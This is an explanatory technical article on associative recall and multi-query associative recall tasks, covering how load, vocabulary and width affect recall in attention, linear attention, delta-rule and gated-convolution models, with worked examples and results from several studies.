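# Associative recall tasks of adjustable difficulty, and what they show about how much language models can retrieve

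## The associative recall task and the settings that make it harder

Associative recall is a memory test for neural networks. An experimenter shows a model a list of key-value pairs and then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to return that key's value. Researchers use the test mainly on language models, because predicting the next word in ordinary text often requires the same kind of recall. For example, if a biography introduces Tim Rice on its first page, a model that reads "Tim" on the fifth page should predict "Rice" as a likely next word.

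The pairs are random and change with every input, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of small tests for comparing network designs, uses this to distinguish recall from memorisation, in which a key has the same value throughout training. In recall, the same key may have the value 2 in one sequence and 8 in the next.

The task is useful for studying failure because its difficulty is adjustable. An experimenter can add pairs, enlarge the vocabulary, pad the input with irrelevant text or shrink the model until there are enough failures to count and examine. Much of the evidence comes from very small models trained only on this task (those in *Tasklets* have 150,000 to 200,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts). The language models that people use are many thousands of times larger and learned from text. It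 is far from obvious that a limit found in the small models predicts where the large ones fail, which may depend more on training, the position of a pair in the input, and interference between pairs.

### A short sequence worked by hand

A model given the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 C should continue it with 6. The keys are A, B and C, their values are 4, 3 and 6, and the final C is the query. This example is shortened from one in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), a study of recall in several kinds of language model. Each symbol is a token, the unit in which a language model reads text. In real text, a token is a word or a piece of one. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can read and write.

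The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of learned numbers whose length is called the model width. A stack of layers then mixes information between positions and transforms it at each position. Finally, the model converts the resulting list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its answer.

The model needs two steps to answer. It has to tie each value to the key before it, then match the query to one of those keys and copy its value across. The first step is necessary because these models read from left to right, so the model computed everything at the earlier C before it read the 6. The 6 comes one position later, and its own embedding contains no information about C.

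Softmax attention, the standard operation in a transformer, keeps every earlier token available and can do this in two layers. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, describe how. In the first layer each position looks exactly one place back and copies what it finds there, so the position of the 6 now holds both C and 6. In the second layer the final C looks for a position that holds a C in the key part of its list. To do so, the layer multiplies each position's numbers by learned matrices and gets three new lists, which it also calls a query, a key and a value. (Eyuboglu and colleagues warn about this overlap in vocabulary, which confuses nearly everyone: the attention layer's keys and values are not the task's keys and values.) The layer scores each position by the dot product of the final C's query list with that position's key list. The softmax function turns those scores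 into positive weights that add up to one:

weight of position i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all positions j

The output is the sum of the value lists, each multiplied by its weight. If the position of the 6 scores 5 and the other six positions score 0, the correct position gets about 96% of the weight, and the output is almost entirely the value list for the 6.

A fixed-state model, such as Mamba or linear attention, cannot look back, because it has compressed everything so far into a memory of constant size. The simplest rule of this kind, which Zuhri and colleagues give as the starting point for many newer designs, keeps a matrix S. At each token the model adds the product of a value vector and a key vector, and it answers by multiplying the matrix by the query vector:

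S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ, output(t) = S(t) q(t)

For example, let A be (1, 0, 0), B be (0, 1, 0) and C be (0, 0, 1), and treat the values as plain numbers. Writing the three pairs gives 4A + 3B + 6C = (4, 3, 6). Taking the dot product with C gives 6. The memory still holds only three numbers after a million tokens. A fourth key can't be perpendicular to all three, so reading one pair would also pick up some of the others. This is one form of interference, which is an error in retrieving one pair caused by other pairs or filler text.

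This rule also requires the tying step, though less obviously. It multiplies a key vector and a value vector from the same position, so the key vector at the 6 has to carry information about the C one place earlier. Many fixed-state models get this information from a short convolution, an operation that blends each token with the few tokens before it.

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether large models actually use these two steps by interfering with models as they ran. In a text where "Oslo" follows "Anna", they disturbed the path that carries "Anna" into the position of "Oslo", and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one shrank. Then they restored only the attention key at the position of the value. In Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly released language model, the disturbance reduced the lead by 1.44 points, and restoring the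 key brought back 1.42. Restoring the attention value, the query or the key at some other position did far less. In models that combine recurrent layers with attention, the tying happened mostly in the recurrent layers and the matching in the attention layer that followed. The two-step account therefore holds for at least one model that wasn't built for the task.

### Early versions

Networks for associative memory go back to Willshaw and colleagues in 1969 and Hopfield in 1982. The task took something like its present form when Graves, Wayne and Danihelka used it in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) to test a network with an external memory. They showed the network a list of items, each made of 18 random bits, then repeated one item and asked for the next. Training lists had two to six items. The new network came close to zero error within about 30,000 training lists, while an LSTM, the usual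 recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million. One version of the new network remained nearly perfect on lists of 12. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues switched to letters and digits: after c9k8j3f1 and the query c, the answer is 9. They also varied the size of the network. An LSTM gave the wrong digit 60.81% of the time with 20 recurrent units and 1.85% of the time with 50, and made no errors with 100. Adding a rapidly changing matrix memory, similar to the matrix S above, cut the error at 20 units to 1.81%. In *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory* (2018), two earlier designs failed outright on a longer version of the task, but a network combining both ideas still performed it accurately.

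### What an experimenter can change

The number of pairs a model must keep available at once is its load. A fixed-state model stores every pair in the same set of numbers, so a higher load strains its storage. *Memory by Design* (2026) trains models on 16 to 64 pairs and tests them on 96 to 256, which is 6 to 16 pairs per key dimension. Softmax attention keeps each pair separate, but extra pairs still take attention weight from the right one. With 64 pairs and the same scores as in the example above, the right position's share drops from 96% to 54%, unless the model learns to score matches higher. A model's capacity is the load it can handle at a stated accuracy, so a capacity figure means little without that accuracy.

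A larger vocabulary increases the information in each value and makes token embeddings harder to keep distinct. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, puts the minimum storage for n pairs at n·log₂V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. For 64 pairs and 8,192 tokens, that is 832 bits. The small fixed-state model that Larson (2026) trained for *Constant-Memory Recall* has 262,144 bits of state, and its 32 pairs need only about 500 bits by this count, even if the values come from the whole GPT-2 vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Such a model is therefore unlikely to run out of raw storage first. When there are fewer tokens than embedding dimensions, each token can have its own direction. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier tests had used 40 tokens or fewer. Their own tests used 8,192 tokens with widths from 64 to 512, so tokens had to share directions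 and were easier to mistake for one another.

Reducing a model's width or state size also makes the task harder, by an amount that depends on the model's design. The two-layer attention solution needs only enough width to hold two tokens side by side, and attention solved the task at width 64 for every input length Arora and colleagues tried, up to 512 tokens. In a fixed-state model, a smaller width usually also means a smaller state, which leaves less room for pairs.

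Filler is text that belongs to no pair, and distance is the number of tokens between a pair and its query. Both test whether the model retains a pair until it is queried, and both are easy to confuse with load, because adding pairs also lengthens the input. Larson separated them from load by keeping the 32 pairs fixed and adding filler until the input reached 1,798 tokens. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% in all three training runs. But that filler was repetitive and easy to ignore, and Larson does not take the result as evidence that the model resists interference from new, competing pairs. Zuhri and colleagues use harder filler in their noisy version of the task, where random distractors can land between a key and its value. A model that looks one token back from the value may then find a distractor instead of the key, so this filler makes it harder to tie the key to its value as well as to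 retain the pair.

Longer inputs can make recall less accurate even without more distinct keys. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) pairs capital letters with six-digit numbers and lengthens the input from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens by repeating pairs, so the number of distinct keys stays the same. The queried pair appears only once. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 95.18% accuracy at 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts, and did progressively worse on longer inputs, despite a standard adjustment for them. If the number of keys had also grown, it would have been easy to attribute the decline to them.

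The last setting is the number of queries. With a single query at the end of the input, a model only has to do one lookup from one known position, whereas many queries at different distances require the lookup to work from any position. Arora and colleagues introduced this multi-query version, MQAR, because some models passed the single-query test but still recalled poorly in real text.

### Accuracy and chance

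Accuracy per query is the share of queries for which the model's highest-scoring token is the right value. Some studies count more strictly, so two published accuracies may differ because of how they were counted. Zuhri and colleagues give a sequence credit only if the model gets all 32 of its queries right. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per query would do that in only about 72% of sequences. They call a task solved when the model gets 90% of sequences right, which corresponds to roughly 99.7% accuracy per query.

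Chance accuracy also needs care, because it can reasonably be defined in two ways. Suppose a sequence has 32 pairs with different values, drawn from 4,096 possible ones. Guessing from all possible values is right once in 4,096 tries, or 0.02% of the time. Guessing only from the values in the sequence, without knowing which key each belongs to, is right once in 32 tries, or 3.1%. A model can therefore score 3%, more than a hundred times the first chance level, without associating any key with its value. Larson avoids the ambiguity by comparing only the scores of the 32 tokens present and setting chance at 1/32. However, this measures a choice from a short list, which is easier than producing the answer from the full vocabulary.

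In the early results of Ba and colleagues, three of the four networks with 20 units had error rates between 60% and 62%. These networks did better than blind guessing among the ten digits, which is wrong 90% of the time, but they may have only kept track of which digits had appeared and learned almost nothing about which letter went with which digit. If each sequence had four pairs, as in the printed examples, a network that ignored the letters and always answered with the most common digit in the sequence would be wrong 61.7% of the time.

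### Why produce failures on purpose

At an error rate of 0.1%, a researcher needs about 100,000 queries to collect 100 failures, a reasonable number to start sorting. At 20%, 500 queries are enough. The failures can be sorted by whether the model returned another value from the list, which points to a bad match, or a token that wasn't in the list, and by whether the missed pair came early or late. Interventions like those of Cheng and colleagues run the model several times on each prompt, so needing 200 times fewer prompts can determine whether anyone does the study.

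All of this assumes that models fail under a heavy load in much the same way as they occasionally fail under a light one. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers trained transformers on about the smallest memory task possible, which is to return the bit that the latest "write" instruction stored and ignore everything in between. The models could look perfect on new sequences like those they were trained on. To bring out rare errors, the researchers tested them on more than 300,000 sequences from altered mixtures, some with very long gaps between writes and some with hardly any gaps. Models lost track of distant writes in the sparse sequences and made errors over short distances in the dense ones. Heavy dropout (randomly blanking parts of the embeddings during training) and sharper attention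 helped most with the long gaps, while fixed position embeddings helped most with the short ones. The researchers found it very hard to reduce both kinds of error reliably.

In that experiment, the kind of failure depended on how the error rate was raised. Increasing the number of pairs in associative recall could also change the kind of failure. With 256 pairs, a model may fail on one query in five because of interference, while with five pairs the same model may fail on one in a thousand because of an odd token or an awkward position. It is not yet known whether the two kinds of failure share a cause.

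## The 2021 test of how many pairs linear attention can hold

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, predicted how many key-value pairs linear attention could hold, then tested the prediction by adding pairs until it failed. Linear attention was then a new substitute for softmax attention that needed less computation. Softmax attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the input length, while linear attention does the same amount of work for every token. The researchers argued that linear attention's fixed-size memory can hold only as many pairs as its keys have dimensions, and they designed a recall task to check.

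### How attention becomes a sum of products

Suppose we take softmax attention and remove the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q:

output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

Every term ends in q, so we can take q outside the sum:

output = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ) q = S q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a model can build it up one token at a time and discard the individual keys and values. This part is the matrix S from the worked example above. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) points out that without the softmax, a model that stores every key and value can do no more than one that stores only S. Storing them all helps a transformer only because the softmax can pick sharply among them.

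In practice, linear attention first passes keys and queries through a feature map, a function that turns each vector into a new, often longer one with no negative entries. It also divides the output by a total so that the weights add up to one. The argument stays the same, except that the relevant dimension, called d from here on, is the length of the vectors after the map.

### Reading one pair and getting the others

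Reading the memory with key i gives

S kᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ·kᵢ) + sum of vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ) over all j ≠ i

The first term is the right value, scaled by the squared length of its key. The second is interference from all the other values, each scaled by the dot product of its key and key i. For example, if two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6 and their values are 4 and 3, reading the first returns 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8.

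Interference disappears for every possible set of values only if all the overlaps are zero, that is, if the keys are mutually orthogonal (perpendicular). At most d nonzero keys can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. Suppose that some combination c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + cₙkₙ of such keys equals zero. Taking the dot product with k₁ removes every term but the first and leaves c₁(k₁·k₁) = 0, so c₁ is zero, and so are the other coefficients by the same argument. No key is therefore a combination of the others, and a space of d dimensions holds at most d vectors with that property.

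Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) proved in *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* that a model can't recall more than d pairs perfectly, even if it writes with one set of vectors and reads with another. Using separate vectors allows the keys to overlap, as long as each query overlaps only its own key. But to answer N queries perfectly, the N-by-N table of attention weights still has to be the identity matrix, which has rank N, and a table built from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. Beyond d pairs, the squared errors over all N entries of the list add up to at least N − d.

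### Noise from random keys

Orthogonal keys are the best case. For a more ordinary one, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculated what happens when the entries of every key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of key i is then about d, so the right value comes back multiplied by d, with an energy (squared size) proportional to d². The overlap of any other key with key i averages zero but has a variance of about d, so each of the other N − 1 pairs adds noise energy proportional to d. If the values are of similar size,

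noise energy / signal energy ≈ (N − 1)d / d² = (N − 1)/d

With d = 64, the noise has a quarter of the signal's energy at 17 pairs (16/64) and as much as the signal at 65 pairs (64/64). Interference starts with the second pair and grows steadily, so retrieval doesn't suddenly get worse at 64 pairs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) notes that the maximum number of pairs also "depends sharply on how retrieval is defined". A model that only has to pick the best-scoring token can tolerate more noise than one that has to reproduce the value exactly.

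The exponential in softmax attention gives a good match far more weight than a chance overlap. With the usual scaling, the 64 in Zhong and colleagues' formula for the linear case becomes exp(14), or about 1.2 million. At 65 pairs, the noise would have less than a ten-thousandth of the signal's energy.

### The experiment

Schlag and colleagues gave a model a list of key-value pairs followed by one query. Each key and each value appeared once, so the number of unique keys equaled the number of pairs the model had to store. They varied this number from 20 to 600 in increments of 20 and trained a new model for each size. The model was little more than a memory with learned key embeddings, which had dimension 64 before any feature map. It received each key together with its value, so it didn't have to link them first, and the task tested only storage and matching. The loss was half the squared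 distance between the returned vector and the correct one, so the model had to reproduce the value, not just rank it first. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.001 or made no progress for 1,000 steps.

The feature maps differed mainly in how many dimensions they produced. The simplest, which Katharopoulos and colleagues had introduced in 2020, keeps the original 64 dimensions. FAVOR+, from the Performer model, uses random vectors to approximate the softmax. Schlag and colleagues added their own map, DPFP, which sets negative numbers to zero and then multiplies pairs of coordinates. For a two-dimensional key, it produces four products, one for each quadrant of the plane, and only the product for the key's quadrant is above zero. Keys in different quadrants therefore become orthogonal, so a two-dimensional key space can supply four orthogonal keys instead of two.

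| Memory | Dimensions after the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear attention | 64 | Errors from about 60 pairs |
| DPFP, smallest version | 128 | Errors on approaching 128 pairs |
| DPFP, middle version | 256 | Errors on approaching 256 pairs |
| DPFP, largest version | 384 | Errors on approaching 384 pairs |
| FAVOR+ | 128, 256 and 1,024 | Never reached zero loss |
| Softmax attention | No fixed limit | Best overall, but struggled to converge above 500 pairs |

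The first four rows fit the prediction well, although the test can't locate a limit exactly because it increased the number of pairs in steps of 20. With 40 pairs, random keys would produce noise with about 60% of the signal's energy, but the trained model had almost no error, so it must have learned keys and queries that barely interfered.

FAVOR+ failed even at 20 pairs with 1,024 dimensions, where lack of capacity can't have been the problem. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) separates the error of such memories into noise from using a limited number of random features and interference from the arrangement of the keys. The noise is the more likely cause here, particularly because Schlag and colleagues redrew the random vectors for every training batch.

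Rux and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, also with 64-dimensional keys and up to 600 pairs. Finite feature maps again reached roughly zero loss only when the number of pairs was below their dimension. But one of their other designs began to fail at around 40 pairs, despite a proof that it could store at least 128, so training had failed to find a solution that existed. A similar training failure may explain the trouble with softmax attention above 500 pairs, because Rux and colleagues also proved that its capacity in this sense is unlimited, though it has other limits in practice.

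### The delta rule

A second weakness of a memory that only adds is that it doesn't replace an old value with a new one, even when it has room to spare. In the earlier example, the memory for A, B and C was (4, 3, 6). If B gets the new value 9, adding 9B makes the memory (4, 12, 6), and reading B returns 12, the sum of the old and new values.

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, avoids this by reading before it writes. The model looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference:

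S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t) [v(t) − S(t−1)k(t)] k(t)ᵀ

In the example, the lookup returns 3, the difference is 6, and the memory becomes (4, 9, 6). The write strength β is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current input. At β = ½, B would return 6, halfway between the old and new values. Schlag and colleagues compared the delta rule with one that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time, which shrinks the whole memory to make room for each new pair. At β = ½, that rule also gives 6 for B, but it cuts A from 4 to 2 and C from 6 to 3, while the delta rule leaves A and C unchanged.

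It can do so only because the keys are orthogonal. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that a correction also changes the values under any overlapping keys. Suppose the model starts again from (4, 3, 6) and stores the value 10 under a fourth key, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The lookup returns 4.8, so the model adds 5.2 times the key. The new pair now reads back correctly, but A has gone from 4 to about 7.1 and B from 3 to about 7.2. Plain addition would do worse, returning 10 for A, 11 for B and 14.8 for the new key. The delta rule also doesn't increase the number of pairs the matrix can hold without interference. As *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) explains, the rank of the matrix still can't exceed the key dimension, and once there are too many distinct pairs, new writes damage old ones.

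Schlag and colleagues' second setting tested whether the memory could replace a key's old value with a new one. They drew 40 pairs from 20 keys and 20 values, so keys often reappeared with a new value, and the correct answer was the latest one. The memory had 128 dimensions, so 20 keys were well below its limit. The additive rule failed, as expected, and the delta rule performed better than both the additive rule and two versions of an earlier update rule. The delta rule also did best in every further test, with up to 200 unique keys.

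### From recall to text

The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 40 million parameters and a context of 256 words, softmax attention scored 34.1 and linear attention with the additive rule scored 38.3. Switching to the delta rule lowered linear attention's score to 35.5, which closed two-thirds of the gap.

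Enlarging the memory had much less effect. A model with the additive rule and a DPFP map, which doubled the total dimensions to 256, scored 38.8, slightly worse than before. With the delta rule instead, it scored 35.0. Schlag and colleagues suggest that predicting text may not require exact retrieval, unlike the recall task. That is plausible, but the 256 dimensions were split among eight memories of 32 each, so the memories may still have been too small.

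The recall results also didn't predict translation quality well. FAVOR+, which never reached zero loss on the recall task, matched softmax attention on English-to-German translation when it had 512 dimensions. Both scored 27.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while DPFP scored 27.1 at the same size.

The rules differed most when the model carried its memory from one stretch of text to the next without clearing it. Perplexity rose above 260 with the additive rule and was 29.4 with the delta rule. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a window of past tokens, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size and needed a memory eight times larger to reach 30.1. Being unable to correct old entries seems to have hurt these language models more than the limit on the number of pairs.

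Later models have kept the delta rule. Irie and Gershman report that it has consistently beaten plain addition, in language modelling as well as in tasks such as game playing and image generation. A newer version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets the whole memory fade at a rate that the model controls. Qwen3.5, the model family in which Cheng and colleagues traced the two steps of recall, uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Recall got worse with only one full-attention layer for every seven Gated DeltaNet layers.

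## Multi-query associative recall and the gap it explained

By 2023, several alternatives to the transformer could solve the associative recall task almost perfectly, but they predicted ordinary text less well than a transformer did. Arora and colleagues traced most of the difference to recall, the skill the task was meant to measure. So they designed multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which researchers still use to compare new models.

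### A test that the weaker models passed

The alternatives were gated convolutions, a family that includes H3, Hyena and RWKV. A convolution replaces each token's list of numbers with a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, and each weight depends only on how far back a token is. These weights, together called a filter, are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. Gating multiplies the result, number by number, by another list that the model computes from the input. On long texts, gated convolutions take far less computation than softmax attention.

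*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper on H3, tested two-layer models on inputs of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 10 and a single query at the end. On this test, H3 nearly matched attention, scoring 99.8% to attention's 100%. Two earlier designs scored 86% and 78%, and chance was 25%.

Arora and colleagues then trained 17 language models of several designs on the Pile, a public collection of text. Most had 70 to 360 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens each. Attention models had the lowest perplexity at every size. At about 360 million parameters, attention scored 9.44, against 9.79 for RWKV, 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. These differences are small, but an average over all tokens can hide a large difference on a few of them.

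### Finding recall in ordinary text

Raw text doesn't mark which tokens a model has to recall, so the researchers used a proxy they called an AR hit. An AR hit is the second token of a two-token sequence that has already appeared in the same input but occurred at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens. The earlier appearance ensures that the model can look the answer up in the input, and the frequency limit excludes sequences like "of the" or "Barack Obama", which a model can learn during training.

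In one passage from the Pile, the name of a bistro, Maison Bergey, reappears after more than 700 tokens. A 350-million-parameter attention model completed the name correctly, but an RWKV model of the same size did not. In another passage, Hyena recalled the name of the video game SubSpace over a short distance, but not after more than 1,000 tokens.

AR hits were 6.4% of the tokens, and the models differed far more on them than on the rest. At about 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 1.98 on AR hits, compared with 3.82 for RWKV, 3.83 for Hyena and 4.81 for H3. On all other tokens RWKV was slightly better than attention, at 10.51 against 10.62.

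To work out how much of the overall gap came from AR hits, the researchers used the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

share of the gap = (extra loss on AR hits × fraction of tokens that are AR hits) / extra loss on all tokens

For example, the larger H3 model had 0.89 more loss than attention on AR hits and 0.095 more overall. The published perplexities imply that about 7% of the tokens in this comparison were AR hits. AR hits therefore contributed 0.89 × 0.07 ≈ 0.062 of the overall gap, or about 66%.

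AR hits accounted for an average of 82% of the gap across nine gated convolutions of up to 360 million parameters. The share was about 61% for the smallest models and higher for the others, some of which reached the researchers' cap of 100%. They also trained an attention model and a Hyena model, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. AR hits accounted for only 40% of the gap between these two, so the 82% doesn't carry over to larger models.

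Hyena's weakness at recall persisted, however. The 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena had a perplexity of 3.43 on AR hits, while an attention model with about 70 million parameters had 2.41. Hyena was 20 times larger and was trained on five times as much text. The extra size and training did help on other tokens, where Hyena's perplexity was 11.01 and the small attention model's was 14.76.

The proxy misses any recall that isn't an exact repetition. Arora and colleagues describe a text in which an iPhone is over the writer's budget, so the writer buys an Android phone, which "was much cheaper". Predicting "cheaper" requires the earlier sentence, but no two-token sequence repeats. The count also depends on the text and on how a tokenizer splits it. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) counted only 1.7% of tokens in a newer collection of web pages, though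 newer linear-attention models still trailed softmax attention on those tokens.

### The definition of MQAR

In MQAR, the input is a sequence of tokens x₀, x₁, …, x₍N−1₎. For every position i after the first, the model has to check whether the same token occurred at some earlier position j. If it did, the model should output the token that followed it, x₍j+1₎. For example, take this input:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

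The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The rule is close to the definition of an AR hit, since in both cases the model has to find the previous occurrence of a token and repeat what came next.

Unlike the old task, MQAR has many queries in one sequence, puts them at varying positions, and uses a vocabulary larger than the model's width. All three changes bring the task closer to real text. If 6.4% of tokens are AR hits, a passage of 2,048 tokens contains about 130 of them, and a language model's vocabulary typically has 30,000 to 50,000 tokens.

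Arora and colleagues generated their sequences from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. They put all the pairs at the start and then repeated each key once at a random later position. The distance between the two occurrences followed a power law, as it does in the Pile. Most AR hits there come within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence, but a few come much later.

### How wide a model has to be

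The researchers trained two-layer models with widths from 64 to 512 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. They trained each model on 100,000 sequences, repeated 64 times, and tested it on 3,000 new ones. For each design, they tried four learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters) between 0.0001 and 0.01 and kept the best score. A design could therefore fail because none of the four rates suited it.

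Attention solved every sequence length at width 64. The gated convolutions scored above 90% only when their width was at least the sequence length, so 512 tokens required a width of 512. This would explain the puzzle, because gated convolutions can do recall but need more width as the text gets longer, and the old test was too short to show this.

Eyuboglu and colleagues explain the gap in terms of the distances between repeated tokens. In the example above, A comes back after 10 tokens, B after 16, and C, E and F after 8. These distances change from one sequence to the next. Attention can handle this easily because it compares tokens and then copies from wherever it finds a match. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so it can look back exactly 10 tokens at one position only if it does so at all of them.

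A gated convolution can get around this by using a different filter for each dimension of its lists. One filter can fetch the token 8 places back, another the token 10 places back, and so on for every possible distance. Gating then compares each fetched token with the current one and keeps only the match. A second layer does the same with distances one token shorter, which fetches the value instead of the key. But each position has to hold a copy of the whole sequence so far, so the width has to grow with the sequence length.

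### What the theorems prove

To study all gated convolutions at once, Arora and colleagues defined a minimal one, BaseConv. It multiplies a convolution of the input by a linear function of the input, and it can imitate any other gated convolution with little overhead. They also proved that attention can solve MQAR with a fixed number of layers and a number of parameters that doesn't depend on sequence length. But the proof gives each token in the vocabulary its own dimensions, so a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens requires a width of 24,576. The trained models solved the task with a width of 64, which the proof doesn't explain.

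Zoology also proves that BaseConv can solve MQAR with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the sequence length, using a number of layers that grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the length. The theorem shows only that a solution exists. The finding that a gated convolution must be as wide as the sequence is long comes from experiments with two-layer models, not from this proof.

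A follow-up, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), proved that BaseConv does need more layers than attention when tokens have the shortest possible binary codes. BaseConv's output is a polynomial in its inputs. Each layer multiplies two expressions, which at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so L layers can reach a degree of at most 2ᴸ. Checking whether two tokens match involves every bit of both, so longer codes require a higher degree and therefore more layers. But doubling the code length from 13 bits (8,192 tokens) to 26 bits (67 million tokens) adds only one layer to this minimum.

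### Filters that depend on the input

If a model chooses its filter after reading the sequence, the filter needs to cover only the distances that matter for that sequence (8, 10 and 16 in the example) instead of every possible distance. Arora and colleagues proved that BaseConv with such filters can solve MQAR in a fixed number of layers, though the resources it needs grow with the number of different distances in the input.

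One way to find the distances is autocorrelation, which slides a copy of the sequence along the original and records which shifts make many tokens match. In the experiments, this reduced the width that BaseConv needed. A hard-coded version that compared the tokens directly reduced it further, to a nearly constant width across sequence lengths. Neither is easy to use in a language model, because the filter depends on the whole sequence and the model has to predict each token before it sees the next.

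A few attention layers are a simpler way to make the mixing of tokens depend on the input. The researchers replaced three layers of a BaseConv language model with attention and varied the positions at which it could operate. These are the perplexities at about 360 million parameters:

| Model | AR hits | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BaseConv | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| With attention at random positions | 6.17 | 12.94 |
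| With attention only at tokens that had occurred before | 2.35 | 9.54 |
| With attention at 256 positions that the model chose | 2.61 | 9.59 |
| With attention everywhere, in three layers | 1.95 | 8.59 |
| Attention in every layer | 1.98 | 9.44 |

This is better evidence for the recall explanation than the 82%, because it comes from changing the model. Attention only at repeated tokens closed 85% of the gap in loss on AR hits and almost all of the overall gap in perplexity, while attention at random positions made the model worse. The control result was less clear at the smaller size, where attention at random positions reduced perplexity on AR hits from 8.68 to 5.33, though attention at repeated tokens reduced it further, to 2.70.

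### Distance and load

The width that gated convolutions needed in these experiments reflects their trouble reaching back over many different distances. Schlag and colleagues had tested a different limit in 2021, the number of pairs that linear attention can store. Arora and colleagues also tested this storage limit, using RetNet, a fixed-state model that keeps a matrix memory like that of linear attention but lets old entries fade. With the length fixed at 256 tokens, RetNet needed more width as the load rose from 8 pairs to 64.

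The proof that the model's memory must grow with the number of pairs uses two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of N random bits. She turns it into N pairs, each with a position as the key and the bit at that position as the value. She then runs the model over the pairs and sends Bob only the model's memory, which he can query with any position to read off the bit. By a known theorem, Alice's message must contain on the order of N bits for this to work, so the memory must too.

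The argument applies to any fixed-state model, but 64 one-bit values take up very little of a matrix memory. RetNet, like Larson's small model, is unlikely to run out of raw storage first, so it more likely needed extra width because of interference or training.

Sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend to only a fixed number of earlier ones, failed more predictably. With a window of 32 tokens, it did well up to 16 pairs, which take up 32 tokens, and got worse beyond that. With a window of 8, it did badly at every number of pairs tested.

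### A first check in large pretrained models

Arora and colleagues also tested two publicly released models with 7 billion parameters, RWKV-Raven and the transformer Llama 2. They didn't know how often each two-token sequence had appeared in the models' training data, so they couldn't identify AR hits. They gave the models an MQAR test instead, without training them on it.

To build the test, Eyuboglu and colleagues randomly combined tokens from a passage of the Pile into key-value pairs and placed each pair twice in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. They filled the remaining space with a single repeated token. Each sequence contained 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 pairs, with 1,000 sequences for each number of pairs. They measured the model's perplexity on the value at the second occurrence of its key.

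Llama 2's perplexity stayed flat as the load grew, while RWKV's rose. The sequences always had 1,024 tokens, so longer inputs can't explain the rise. The amount of filler fell from 960 tokens at the lowest load to none at the highest, but the filler was a single repeated token, which should be easy to ignore. The most likely cause is the load, which would mean that a weakness of small, task-trained models also appears in a large model trained on text.

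The comparison has only one model of each kind, though, and the two were trained on different data. It also measures perplexity, which doesn't show how many pairs RWKV could recall at a given accuracy. Both models are now old. RWKV-Raven belongs to the fourth version of RWKV, and later versions handle recall much better.

### Separating the number of pairs from the length

Many versions of MQAR still increase the number of key-value pairs and the sequence length together. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) and *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) both set the number of pairs to a quarter of the length. In *Kernelized Linear Attention*, one design with a fixed-size memory scores 99.9% with 256 pairs in 1,024 tokens and 57.2% with 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. Because the length also changed, it's unclear from these scores alone how much of the drop comes from the extra pairs.

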